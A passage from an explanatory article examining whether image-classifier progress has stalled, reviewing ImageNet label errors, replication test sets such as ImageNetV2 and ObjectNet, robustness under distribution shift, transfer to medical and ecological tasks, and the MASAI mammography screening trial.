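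A network can learn such errors because the training labels came from the same process as the validation labels. Nearly all the validation photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, show domestic ferrets. If the training photographs do too, a network scores best by labelling domestic ferrets as black-footed. But a model may also agree with a rejected label because the object looks like the wrong class or because the new label is wrong.

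### How much error is left

EVA-02 gets 8.6% of photographs wrong under the new labels, so by this measure the task is not solved. Vasudevan and colleagues had estimated an error of only 1.4% for a comparable network. Most of the difference comes from the labels. On the 20,000 photographs that Shankar's team had relabelled, EVA-02 scores 96.3% with that team's labels and 91.2% with the new ones, leaving out photographs without a valid label. Shankar's team had judged the predictions of existing networks and rejected the original label on only 2.3% of the photographs they kept. Volkov's annotators labelled each photograph afresh and rejected the original label on 8.6%.

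Fresh labels avoid the blind spot of the earlier audits, but they contain errors too. Kisel and colleagues had annotators re-examine photographs where the first annotators had rejected the original label and GPT-4o disagreed with the new ones. When such a photograph had a single new label, that label was completely wrong 50.6% of the time. These disputed cases made up about half of the single-label corrections, so roughly a quarter of those corrections were wrong. Volkov's second pass should catch many such errors. If a quarter of the 4,150 rejected labels had been right, the ceiling would be about 93.5% instead of 91.4%.

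Volkov and colleagues list other weaknesses. The annotators all came from Europe, and none was an expert on the animal species they had to tell apart. The software's suggestions may have influenced them, and a wrong class definition would have affected every photograph in the class. The new labels cover only the validation set, so the networks had still trained on the old ones.

Between EfficientNet-L2, from 2020, and EVA-02, from a few years later, error fell by only 9% on the corrected labels, compared with 15% on the original ones. On photographs whose original label was valid, however, it fell by about 25%, from 4.2% to 3.2%. Networks therefore did keep improving on these photographs, though two networks are too few to show how fast. Record accuracy has barely risen since 2022, but it is so close to the ceiling that this is little evidence of whether image classifiers have stopped improving.

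### Scores of multimodal language models

GPT-5.4's 77.64% looks poor beside EVA-02's 91.38%, but a multimodal language model's score depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 625 photographs in several ways and scored it on the original labels:

| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four options, three of them random wrong classes | 99.6% |
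| Four options, three of them classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes as options | 74.7% |

The multiple-choice tests are far easier than choosing among all 1,000 classes, as supervised networks do. But the full list also causes problems, because models sometimes answer with a class that is not on it. LLaVA-OneVision, a freely available model, did so for 27% of the photographs. When Kisel and colleagues replaced each such answer with the listed class closest in meaning, the model's score rose from 43% to 53%. When they let it answer freely and matched all its answers to classes in the same way, it scored 62%.

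Accuracy also depends on how the photographs are grouped. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 43% to 27% when it received ten photographs at a time instead of one. GPT-4o's rose from 76% to 86% when all the photographs in a batch had the same original label, because the model tended to repeat its answer. A ten-point difference between two published scores may therefore come entirely from how the models were tested.

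After an expert relabelled 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets, GPT-4o scored higher than EVA-02, by 84% to 81%. On the original labels, EVA-02 had led by 74% to 64%. With so few photographs, the three-point gap on the expert's labels could easily be due to chance.

### Errors in datasets derived from ImageNet

Researchers have built many other tests on ImageNet's list of classes, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in six of these tests, using the photographs on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. On ImageNet itself, their shared answer was wrong for 4.7% of these photographs, judging by the new labels and counting only the classes that ImageNetV2 also uses. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the official label for 11.2%. Volkov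 and colleagues attributed the extra 6.4 points to bad labels, which comes to 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs. The same method gives 436 of 18,574 for ObjectNet and 2,861 of 50,889 for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

These figures are lower bounds, as Volkov and colleagues call them, only if the two models are as reliable on the new pictures as on ImageNet's. This is doubtful for tests designed to be harder. ImageNet-A, for instance, consists of photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong, so some of the 433 suspected label errors among its 7,500 photographs may be mistakes that both models made.

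## Tests on newly collected images

Researchers have spent years choosing whatever works best on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, so a high score may partly reflect how well a network suits those particular photographs. A direct check is to collect new photographs of the same classes and test existing networks on them without further training.

Scores could fall for three reasons. The new photographs may be harder by chance, although in a set of 10,000 chance accounts for only about one percentage point. Researchers may have overfitted to the old test by trying many designs and keeping those that scored best on it. Or the new photographs may differ systematically from the old ones, which is called distribution shift. Researchers cannot distinguish overfitting from distribution shift using one network's score, but comparing many networks from different years can help. Later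 networks come from more rounds of tuning on the old test, so if overfitting caused the drop, they should lose more accuracy than earlier ones.

### ImageNetV2

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process as closely as they could:

1. They searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had also used, and took only photographs uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's.
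2. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 pictures and had them select those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture. The share of workers who selected a picture is its "selection frequency". The grids also contained some of ImageNet's own validation photographs, which gave the researchers selection frequencies for the old test too.
3. They picked ten new photographs per class so that the selection frequencies matched. If 40% of ImageNet's pictures of a class had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones.
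4. They reviewed the photographs by hand and removed any with incorrect labels.

The resulting 10,000 photographs are called ImageNetV2. Most networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on them. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of four networks and of Fisher vectors, a leading method from before AlexNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
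| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet-5 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The top-5 accuracy of PNASNet-5, the best network of 2018, fell from 96% to 90% on the newly collected images, which puts the network between the contest winners of 2013 and 2014. Recht and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of roughly five years of progress.

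But the networks stayed in almost the same order, and the later ones lost slightly less than AlexNet. Their scores lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on ImageNet therefore came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new photographs. Overfitting would have made later gains on the new photographs smaller. The pattern was even clearer on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. A later network trained with a method called AutoAugment beat a standard ResNet by 4.9 points on the old test and by 10.3 points on a new one.

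Ludwig Schmidt, one of the researchers, gives further evidence in lecture slides with the same title as the paper. Schmidt cites a study of 120 machine-learning competitions and a retest of the handwritten digits in MNIST, neither of which found much overfitting. This is partly because networks tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing the best of them leaves little room to fit a test's quirks. The suspicion of overfitting persisted after the ImageNetV2 paper, however. Schmidt quotes a blog post from September 2019, seven months later, that called the record-breaking of the mid-2010s "crowdsourced overfitting".

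Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning on the old test had inflated every network's score by the same amount, because the line would look the same either way. But this kind of overfitting would not affect the rate of progress, so it matters little to the claim of a slowdown.

### Harder photographs

It is tempting to conclude from the slope of 1.11 that later networks cope better with new pictures. But harder pictures alone can produce such a slope, as a simple model from the same paper shows. Suppose that each network has a skill s, and that the difficulty of the pictures in a test follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network's accuracy is then

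Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all pictures in a test be equally difficult (σ = 0), and let μ = 0 for the original ImageNet. AlexNet's 56.5% then corresponds to a skill of 0.16, and PNASNet-5's 82.9% to a skill of 0.95. If the new pictures have a difficulty of 0.34, the model predicts accuracies of 43% and 73%. The measured scores were 44.0% and 72.2%.

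Making the test harder by the same amount for both networks therefore roughly reproduces the drop in scores, the order of the networks and a slope above 1. The slope is above 1 because scores on a harder test are further from 100% and have more room to rise. The value 0.34 was chosen to fit these two networks, and Recht and colleagues do not claim that the model is the true explanation.

As a share of the remaining error, progress was slightly slower on the new photographs. Between AlexNet and PNASNet-5, error fell by 61% on the original photographs and by 50% on the new ones, or 1.3 and 1.0 halvings by the measure used for the contest results. Progress up to 2018 did carry over to new photographs, but whether it was slightly faster or slightly slower there depends on the scale used to measure it.

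Recht and colleagues also found that accuracy depends heavily on which photographs they picked from their pool. They made two more test sets, one from photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected and one from the ten most-selected photographs in each class. On average, networks lost only 3.2 points on the first and gained 2.1 points on the second. The average score varied by about 14 points across all their test sets, even though the researchers had checked the labels in every set. That range is about as large as the one between the best and worst networks they tested from after AlexNet.

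The researchers had matched selection frequency to ImageNet's, so it should not have caused the 11.7-point average drop. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was inaccurate, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a picture.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people would select a clear picture and 50% would select a doubtful one. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, because its makers had already filtered them, but only half of those in the new, unfiltered pool are. If seven out of ten workers selected a picture, then by Bayes' rule it has about an 82% chance of being clear if it came from ImageNet, but only about 33% if it came from the new pool. The new picture is probably worse, even though both have the same selection rate. Matching thousands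 of pictures by selection rate therefore produces a harder test even if nobody makes a mistake.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. On average, 85.2% of workers selected the ImageNet photographs and 80.7% selected those from ImageNetV2, compared with original estimates of 71% and 73% respectively. When the team repeated the matching on the earlier data with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy estimates were causing it.

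They then gave more weight to the new photographs with high selection frequencies so that the two sets matched again, which cut the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even with 40 workers, the frequencies contain some noise, and two statistical corrections for it reduced the drop to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The 3.6-point estimate has a margin of 1.5 points either way and depends on assumptions about the shape of the data. By that estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from how the researchers picked the photographs.

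Some of the rest may have a similar cause. ImageNet's photographs had by then passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones had passed only one. With the corrected slope at 1.01 ± 0.09, there is no longer good evidence that gains were larger on the new photographs, but there is still no sign of overfitting.

The harder photographs still matter after the correction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people score about the same on both sets, while networks score lower on the harder one. Users also take plenty of unclear photographs. But the 11.7 points do not measure the loss on new pictures of the same quality.

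### ObjectNet

ImageNetV2 has the same photographic conventions as ImageNet, as well as the same classes. Photographs from the web tend to show a chair upright, from a usual angle and in a usual place, and a network can learn to rely on all three. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to remove these clues. They had crowd workers photograph specified objects in their own homes, and assigned the rotation, background and viewpoint at random.

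ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, of which 113 are also ImageNet classes. It has no training set, and its licence forbids adjusting a network on its pictures. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove before use. The border makes it possible to detect the pictures in somebody's training data.

Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on the shared classes than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better than older ones on both tests, but the gap stayed wide. Wrong labels cannot explain the gap, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of the photographs in these classes are mislabeled.

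Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the test mixed up two tasks. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while ObjectNet's show objects in cluttered rooms. Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and gave six networks only what was inside the box. Their accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%.

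This improvement looks too large because Borji's scores on the uncropped photographs were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, whose code was not yet public. Borji's scores with cropping were about 10 to 15 points higher than their published scores. Borji calculated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to their best results, and agreed that ObjectNet was much harder than ImageNet.

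Whether cropping is fair depends on the purpose of the test. Borji argues that people also look at one object at a time, so the box helps a network in the same way that eye movements help a person. But somebody who already knew the answer drew the box, and a household robot would have no such help. The comparison with people is also uncertain. People got about 95% right in ObjectNet's small pilot study, but they could name every object in the scene, which is easier than picking one label. Borji also found photographs that people would struggle with, including one of a barely recognizable tennis racket.

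ObjectNet shows that networks depended heavily on seeing objects in their usual settings. It is less useful for estimating accuracy in daily life, where most chairs stand upright on the floor. A network that fails on upside-down chairs may still serve its users well, and the drop in accuracy they would notice is probably smaller than 40 to 45 points.

### Effective robustness

Dileep George had blamed the ObjectNet results on overfitting. However, networks with higher ImageNet scores also did better on the new photographs in both tests. A method that raises accuracy on ObjectNet may therefore do so only by making the network better at recognizing images in general.

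Effective robustness leaves out this general improvement. Taori and colleagues define it as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the shifted test that one would expect from its original score. They estimated β from 78 ordinary networks, by fitting a straight line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)).

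The simpler line that Recht and colleagues fitted is good enough for an example. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on ImageNet, so its expected score on ImageNetV2 is 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2, or 66.7%. Its actual score is 67.0%, so ρ is 0.3 points. ResNet-152 loses more than 11 points on the new photographs, but other networks with the same ImageNet score lose about as much, so it has almost no effective robustness.

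A method with high effective robustness (ρ) may still not be useful, because it may lower accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also checked whether a method raised accuracy on the shifted test compared with the same network without it. For example, networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of whether networks give consistent answers for neighbouring video frames. But among ResNet-50 networks, those with this training scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted test than ordinary ones, and their accuracy fell less under the shift mainly because it was lower to begin with.

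Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Researchers had used special methods, such as training on distorted images, to try to make 86 of the networks more robust. Many of these methods worked against artificial changes, such as added noise, blur or fog, but did little for new photographs. A network's robustness to artificial changes barely predicted its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar distortions, and −0.05 for deliberately misleading changes.

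More training data helped a little. The best results on ImageNetV2 among accurate networks were:

- 2.1 points of effective robustness for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000.
- 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures.
- 1.1 points for Noisy Student, which had also used 300 million pictures from a Google collection. It lost 7.5 points on the new photographs, compared with an expected 8.6.

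Another network trained on the same Google collection was slightly less robust than expected, so a larger dataset did not guarantee greater robustness. Taori and colleagues concluded in 2020 that closing the gaps would probably take new ideas about algorithms.

They also tested networks on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored near zero. Among stronger networks, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

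In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the link between old and new scores holds by training more than 3,000 models and comparing their accuracy on familiar and shifted images. After a similar conversion of the accuracies, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between networks on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. On CIFAR-10, even simple methods from before deep learning fell on the same line. Training a model for longer, making it larger or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not above it.

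The link does not always hold. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the line explained 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among those without pretraining. For breast-tissue samples, accuracy on the hospitals in the training data did not reliably predict accuracy on a new hospital. Networks that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

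Where accuracy on new photographs follows accuracy on ImageNet, any real slowdown on ImageNet should appear on the new photographs as well. Tests on these photographs give no sign that the progress from 2012 to 2018 was an illusion. They do show that, for most of that period, networks became more accurate in general, but the gap between them and a classifier that loses no accuracy under a distribution shift shrank very little.

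### CLIP and the role of training data

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a vision-language model trained on a very large number of web images and their captions. CLIP was clearly above the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that it lost much less accuracy than earlier models under many natural shifts, meaning shifts between real, unaltered photographs. It stood out on ObjectNet, among other tests. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) even calls this robustness human-level, and notes that other vision-language models achieved it too.

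This change did not show up in the record for top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, because a model can be far better than its rivals on unfamiliar images without setting a new record.

Unlike earlier networks, CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels, and it used a different loss and a different, much larger collection of images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* traces the gain to the images and finds that captions contributed little or nothing. The number of images does not seem to be the cause, though, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. Taori and colleagues had already found this with as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. The gain seems to come from the variety of the images, but a year later *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* still called the cause an open question.

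If the training images are responsible, CLIP may not have become better at handling unfamiliar pictures. Those images came from all over the web, and may include so many drawings, odd angles and cluttered kitchens that the test pictures are no longer unfamiliar.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on shifted tests mainly because its training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. The researchers removed training images that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's own images do, then trained CLIP models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still did far better on the shifted tests than ImageNet-trained networks with similar ImageNet scores, so near-copies were not the main reason for CLIP's performance. But the remaining images were still much more varied than ImageNet,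 and that variety may be why CLIP did well. A model may learn what chairs look like from unusual angles by training on thousands of pictures, even if none of them closely resembles a test picture.

Another approach is to make test images that even a web-scale dataset is unlikely to cover. *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark of such images for models trained on web-scale data. It also compares models with people, using a study with students in a perception laboratory.

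CLIP is strong evidence against a slowdown in performance on new photographs, but weak evidence that networks learn more from each example, since much of its advantage came from the data. Someone who uses an image classifier has little reason to care whether its accuracy on odd photographs comes from better learning or from more odd photographs in the training data, but the difference is very important when judging the claim that the learning itself has hardly improved.

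### Photographs from around the world

A stove or a bar of soap can look quite different from one country to another. ImageNet's makers collected photographs from the web, where coverage is uneven, without balancing them by region. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) compared progress on the usual robustness tests with progress on DollarStreet and GeoDE, two sets of photographs from many parts of the world.

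As ImageNet accuracy rose from model to model, accuracy on the usual robustness tests improved by 62.75% on average, compared with 33.5% on GeoDE and 18.9% on DollarStreet. The two geographic datasets contain different classes and were collected differently, so a quirk of one dataset is less likely to explain the result.

Part of the difference may come from the tests used for comparison. Early networks score almost nothing on some tests, such as ImageNet-A, which leaves room for a steep rise, and an average that includes such a test makes progress elsewhere look slow. Even so, someone who judged the field by the usual robustness tests in 2023 would have expected considerably more improvement on images of homes around the world than the models delivered. The study predates the multimodal language models of the last three years, so it cannot show how much of that gap remains.

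## Practical image tasks, in experiments and in use

A clinic that wants to grade eye scans doesn't need ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It would usually take a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the clinic's own labelled scans. If progress on ImageNet is useful in practice, networks with higher ImageNet scores should also do better on the scans after fine-tuning. The tests on new photographs, by contrast, mostly used networks without retraining them.

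### Nineteen networks on six practical tasks

Fang et al. fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to a 2022 design, with ImageNet accuracies between 56.5% and 83.4%. They chose six datasets that specialists had built for a practical purpose. Four came from contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a sponsor's data. The researchers trained each network on each dataset many times with different settings and kept the best result.

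| Task | Classes | Training images | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in pictures from wildlife cameras | 15 | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma, a skin cancer | 2 | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 5 | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
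| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The last two columns cover only the 14 networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope is the points gained on the practical task for each point gained on ImageNet, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Going from the weakest of the 14 networks (71.6% on ImageNet) to the strongest (83.4%) would be expected to add about 0.1 points for eye disease (a slope of 0.01), 1.3 for wildlife cameras and 3.4 for proteins.

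With only 14 networks, the protein and wildlife-camera slopes are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the protein slope, calculated from the published scores, runs from about −0.4 to 1. The other four slopes are more precise, and none is likely to exceed about 0.15. The protein slope also depends a lot on three vision transformers, which use a newer design without the convolutional layers of earlier networks. They scored only 58 to 61 on this task, while the 11 convolutional networks scored 67 to 70.

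The scores of individual networks show when the gains came. The last column of the next table gives the best score among the 12 networks that are newer than VGG (2014) and score above 70% on ImageNet.

| Task | AlexNet | VGG-13 | Best later network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.5 | 71.6 | 83.4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 63.6 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| Eye disease | 88.4 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Proteins | 38.5 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
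| Melanoma | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| Cassava leaves | 82.6 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| Satellite images | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.3 |

Three of the tasks use plain accuracy as their score. The melanoma score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant picture above a random harmless one. The eye disease score, quadratic weighted kappa, measures agreement with the clinicians' grades beyond what chance would produce, and an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. The protein score, macro F1, balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

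On all six tasks, performance improved more between AlexNet and VGG-13 than it did afterwards. On ImageNet, the later gain was almost as large as the earlier one. The last column tends to overstate later progress because it shows the best of 12 networks, chosen after the results were known.

After VGG-13, the remaining error fell by 42% on ImageNet, but only by 14% on the wildlife cameras, 7% on proteins and 4% on eye disease. It fell by 37% on the satellite images, but that is a difference of only 23 pictures out of 5,400. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, these results are some of the best evidence of a slowdown after about 2015.

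### Had the tasks reached their ceiling?

The later networks might have stopped achieving better results because the tasks left no room for improvement, as with the handwritten digits in MNIST. Fang et al. therefore checked whether anyone had done better on the same tasks using other methods. Kaggle contests are useful for this because hundreds of teams have competed for the best score on the same hidden test images.

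The Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society held the eye disease contest to improve screening for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in rural areas. The winning entry scored 0.936 on the hidden test. It combined several networks, used 88,702 additional scans from an earlier contest, and applied more augmentation (altering the training pictures to make them more varied).

Fang et al. then submitted their own networks, trained on the additional scans and on larger images with more augmentation. ResNet-50, from 2015, scored 0.896. Inception-ResNet v2, which is four points better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, got the same score, and ResNet-152 scored 0.890. In a separate comparison, more augmentation alone had raised ResNet-50's score from 0.867 to 0.900. The winning entry included an Inception-ResNet v2 that scored 0.927 by itself, 0.031 higher than Fang et al.'s network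 with the same architecture.

The task clearly had room for improvement, and changes in training and data brought gains that newer architectures did not. (These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, which come from the researchers' own split of the public scans.)

Results in the cassava contest were similar. Its winner reported 89.5% for EfficientNet B4, 89.4% for the much smaller MobileNet and 88.8% for a vision transformer. The three combined scored 91.3%, so none of them alone had reached the highest achievable accuracy. The winner of the protein contest used a single DenseNet-121, a 2016 design, with a different training method.

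The satellite task, by contrast, was probably close to its ceiling. Nearly all the networks scored above 98.5%, and most above 99%. Its slope of 0.00 is therefore weak evidence about whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better in practice.

### Pictures from the web and pictures from elsewhere

An earlier study, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018), found almost the opposite. It compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets, with subjects such as food, birds, cars and flowers. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 0.96 after fine-tuning, and 0.99 when the researchers froze the networks and trained only a simple classifier on their outputs. Simon Kornblith also worked on the later study.

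The two sets of correlations are not directly comparable, because Kornblith et al. averaged over 12 datasets, which cancels out much of the noise, while Fang et al. looked at each dataset separately. But Fang et al. also ran their own procedure on CIFAR-10, one of the 12 earlier datasets, and again found a strong correlation. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the small number of classes in the practical tasks cannot be the main reason for the difference. The training sets in the two studies were also similar in size.

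Another possible explanation is how the networks were first trained on ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues trained all their networks with the same settings. When they used publicly available copies instead, the correlation for frozen networks was low and no longer statistically significant. Some common training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but made the frozen networks much less useful for other tasks. Fang et al. also used public copies, but they fine-tuned the whole network, and Kornblith and colleagues found that the original settings matter much less in that case. The CIFAR-10 result also counts against this explanation.

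Fang et al. prefer an explanation based on where the images came from. All 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, like ImageNet, and by a statistical measure of how much two sets of images differ, they are closer to ImageNet than the practical datasets are. A network that gets better at web photographs of dogs may well get better at web photographs of flowers, but a retina scan has little in common with either.

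Even for web pictures, ImageNet training did not always help much. Inception v4 scored 93.3% on car models after ImageNet training and 92.7% without it. On aircraft, it scored 89.0% and 88.8%. Telling very similar things apart seems to depend on details that a model does not learn from ImageNet's broader classes.

### Foundation models

The networks in both studies had mostly learned from ImageNet. Researchers now often start from foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data for use in many tasks. Fang et al. included an early example, CLIP, whose largest version beat all 19 ImageNet networks on all six tasks. On the wildlife cameras, it scored 83.2%, compared with 78.5% for the best ImageNet network, a much bigger gain than ImageNet architectures had brought on that task since VGG.

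It is hard to say how much of this came from CLIP's training data, because the model was also large and worked with larger images. Fang et al. compared two ResNet-50 networks, one that OpenAI had pretrained on CLIP's data and one pretrained on ImageNet. The CLIP network did better on three tasks and worse on the other three.

A more recent test, *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025), compared 46 models on nine ecology tasks. The tasks use 3.1 million pictures and include sorting plankton, recognizing individual beluga whales and identifying species in camera-trap frames. Stevens froze the models and trained only a simple classifier for each task. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average ecology score. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.42 (another passage of the paper gives 0.55).

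Stevens concludes that, of two models in this upper group, the one with the higher ImageNet score is worse for ecology about 30% of the time. This may be too low, because the calculation uses a formula for Kendall's rank correlation, but 0.42 is a Spearman correlation. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the correct share is about 36%. Given the uncertainty Stevens reports for the correlation, it could be from 27% to 45%.

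The correlation in the upper group is also weaker partly because the models in it have similar ImageNet scores. Other differences between the models then count for more, which lowers the correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. Slopes do not have this problem, so the slopes in Fang et al. are better evidence than the correlations.

Performance on these tasks did improve over time. Only three models set new records for the average score, all of them vision-language models: CLIP with 36.7, SigLIP with 42.0 and SigLIP 2 with 43.5. On the camera-trap task they scored 23.2, 25.7 and 29.3. These scores are low partly because rare species count as much as common ones and partly because Stevens did not fine-tune the models. A system adapted to the camera-trap task scored 66.7, the best published result that Stevens lists for it, so ecologists have better options than using these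 models without fine-tuning.

Studies of medical images have also found that a larger or newer general model is not reliably better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, tested three sizes of DINOv3, a family of models that learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled images. They kept the models frozen for most tasks. The results varied greatly:

- For 14 chest diseases on X-rays, the AUC rose only from 0.779 for the smallest model to 0.787 for the largest. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures, scored 0.777.
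- For 18 abnormalities on CT scans, the middle-sized model did best, with 0.798. CT-CLIP, a model built for such scans, scored 0.731.
- For breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, DINOv3 did no better on microscope slides than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which scored 0.842. UNI, a model trained on tissue slides, scored 0.965.
- On images from a swallowed capsule camera, the best DINOv3 model got 78% right, compared with 99% for a specialized network.

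On the tissue slides, the general model DINOv3 did no better than ResNet-50, a ten-year-old network. A model trained on more relevant images closed more than three quarters of the gap between ResNet-50's AUC and a perfect score. Someone who followed only general vision models would have missed this progress. However, the test does not show how DINOv3 would perform after fine-tuning, which might well have narrowed its gap with the specialized model.

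Specialized models are not always worth the extra computation either. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compares 12 setups on eye scans. For diabetic macular edema (swelling in the center of the retina), a general model with 27.6 million parameters scored 99.2% and a retina-specific one with 303 million scored 99.1%, leaving little room for improvement on that task. The larger, retina-specific model did best at grading the severity of retinopathy, but with only 71% accuracy.

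Models perform still worse, and less predictably, on scans from another source. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific* (2025) reports results for models trained on the Kaggle retinopathy scans and tested on a different set. The largest of three versions of DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) had an AUC of 0.815, the middle-sized one 0.751 and the smallest 0.769. RETFound, a retina-specific model, had 0.799. The differences between RETFound and the largest DINOv2, and between the two smaller DINOv2 versions, were small enough to be due to chance.

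### From one hospital to another

A hospital that buys an image-recognition program usually has different patients and machines from the hospitals that supplied the training images. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of this problem, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Networks were trained on X-rays from some hospitals and tested on X-rays from others, and their performance varied.

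Differences between hospitals can cause a network to make errors that ordinary test scores do not reveal. Suppose one hospital treats many pneumonia patients, another treats few, and their machines produce slightly different images. A network trained on images from both can improve its score by identifying the machine, which indicates the hospital and therefore how likely pneumonia is, without using any information from the lungs. This works on new patients from the same two hospitals, but not at a third hospital with another machine.

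Zech and colleagues' networks are now eight years old, so their results don't represent the current state of medical imaging. The best recent evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where researchers tested a program on real patients in a randomized trial.

### The MASAI trial

In many screening programs, two radiologists look at every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a 2025 study of the German program, notes that there are too few radiologists for the work and that they read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer.

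The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a deep learning program could take over part of the work of reading mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with the program and 52,872 to the usual two readings by radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious spots.

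The final results came out in early 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. A screening method that misses more tumors should lead to more interval cancers.

| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
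| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

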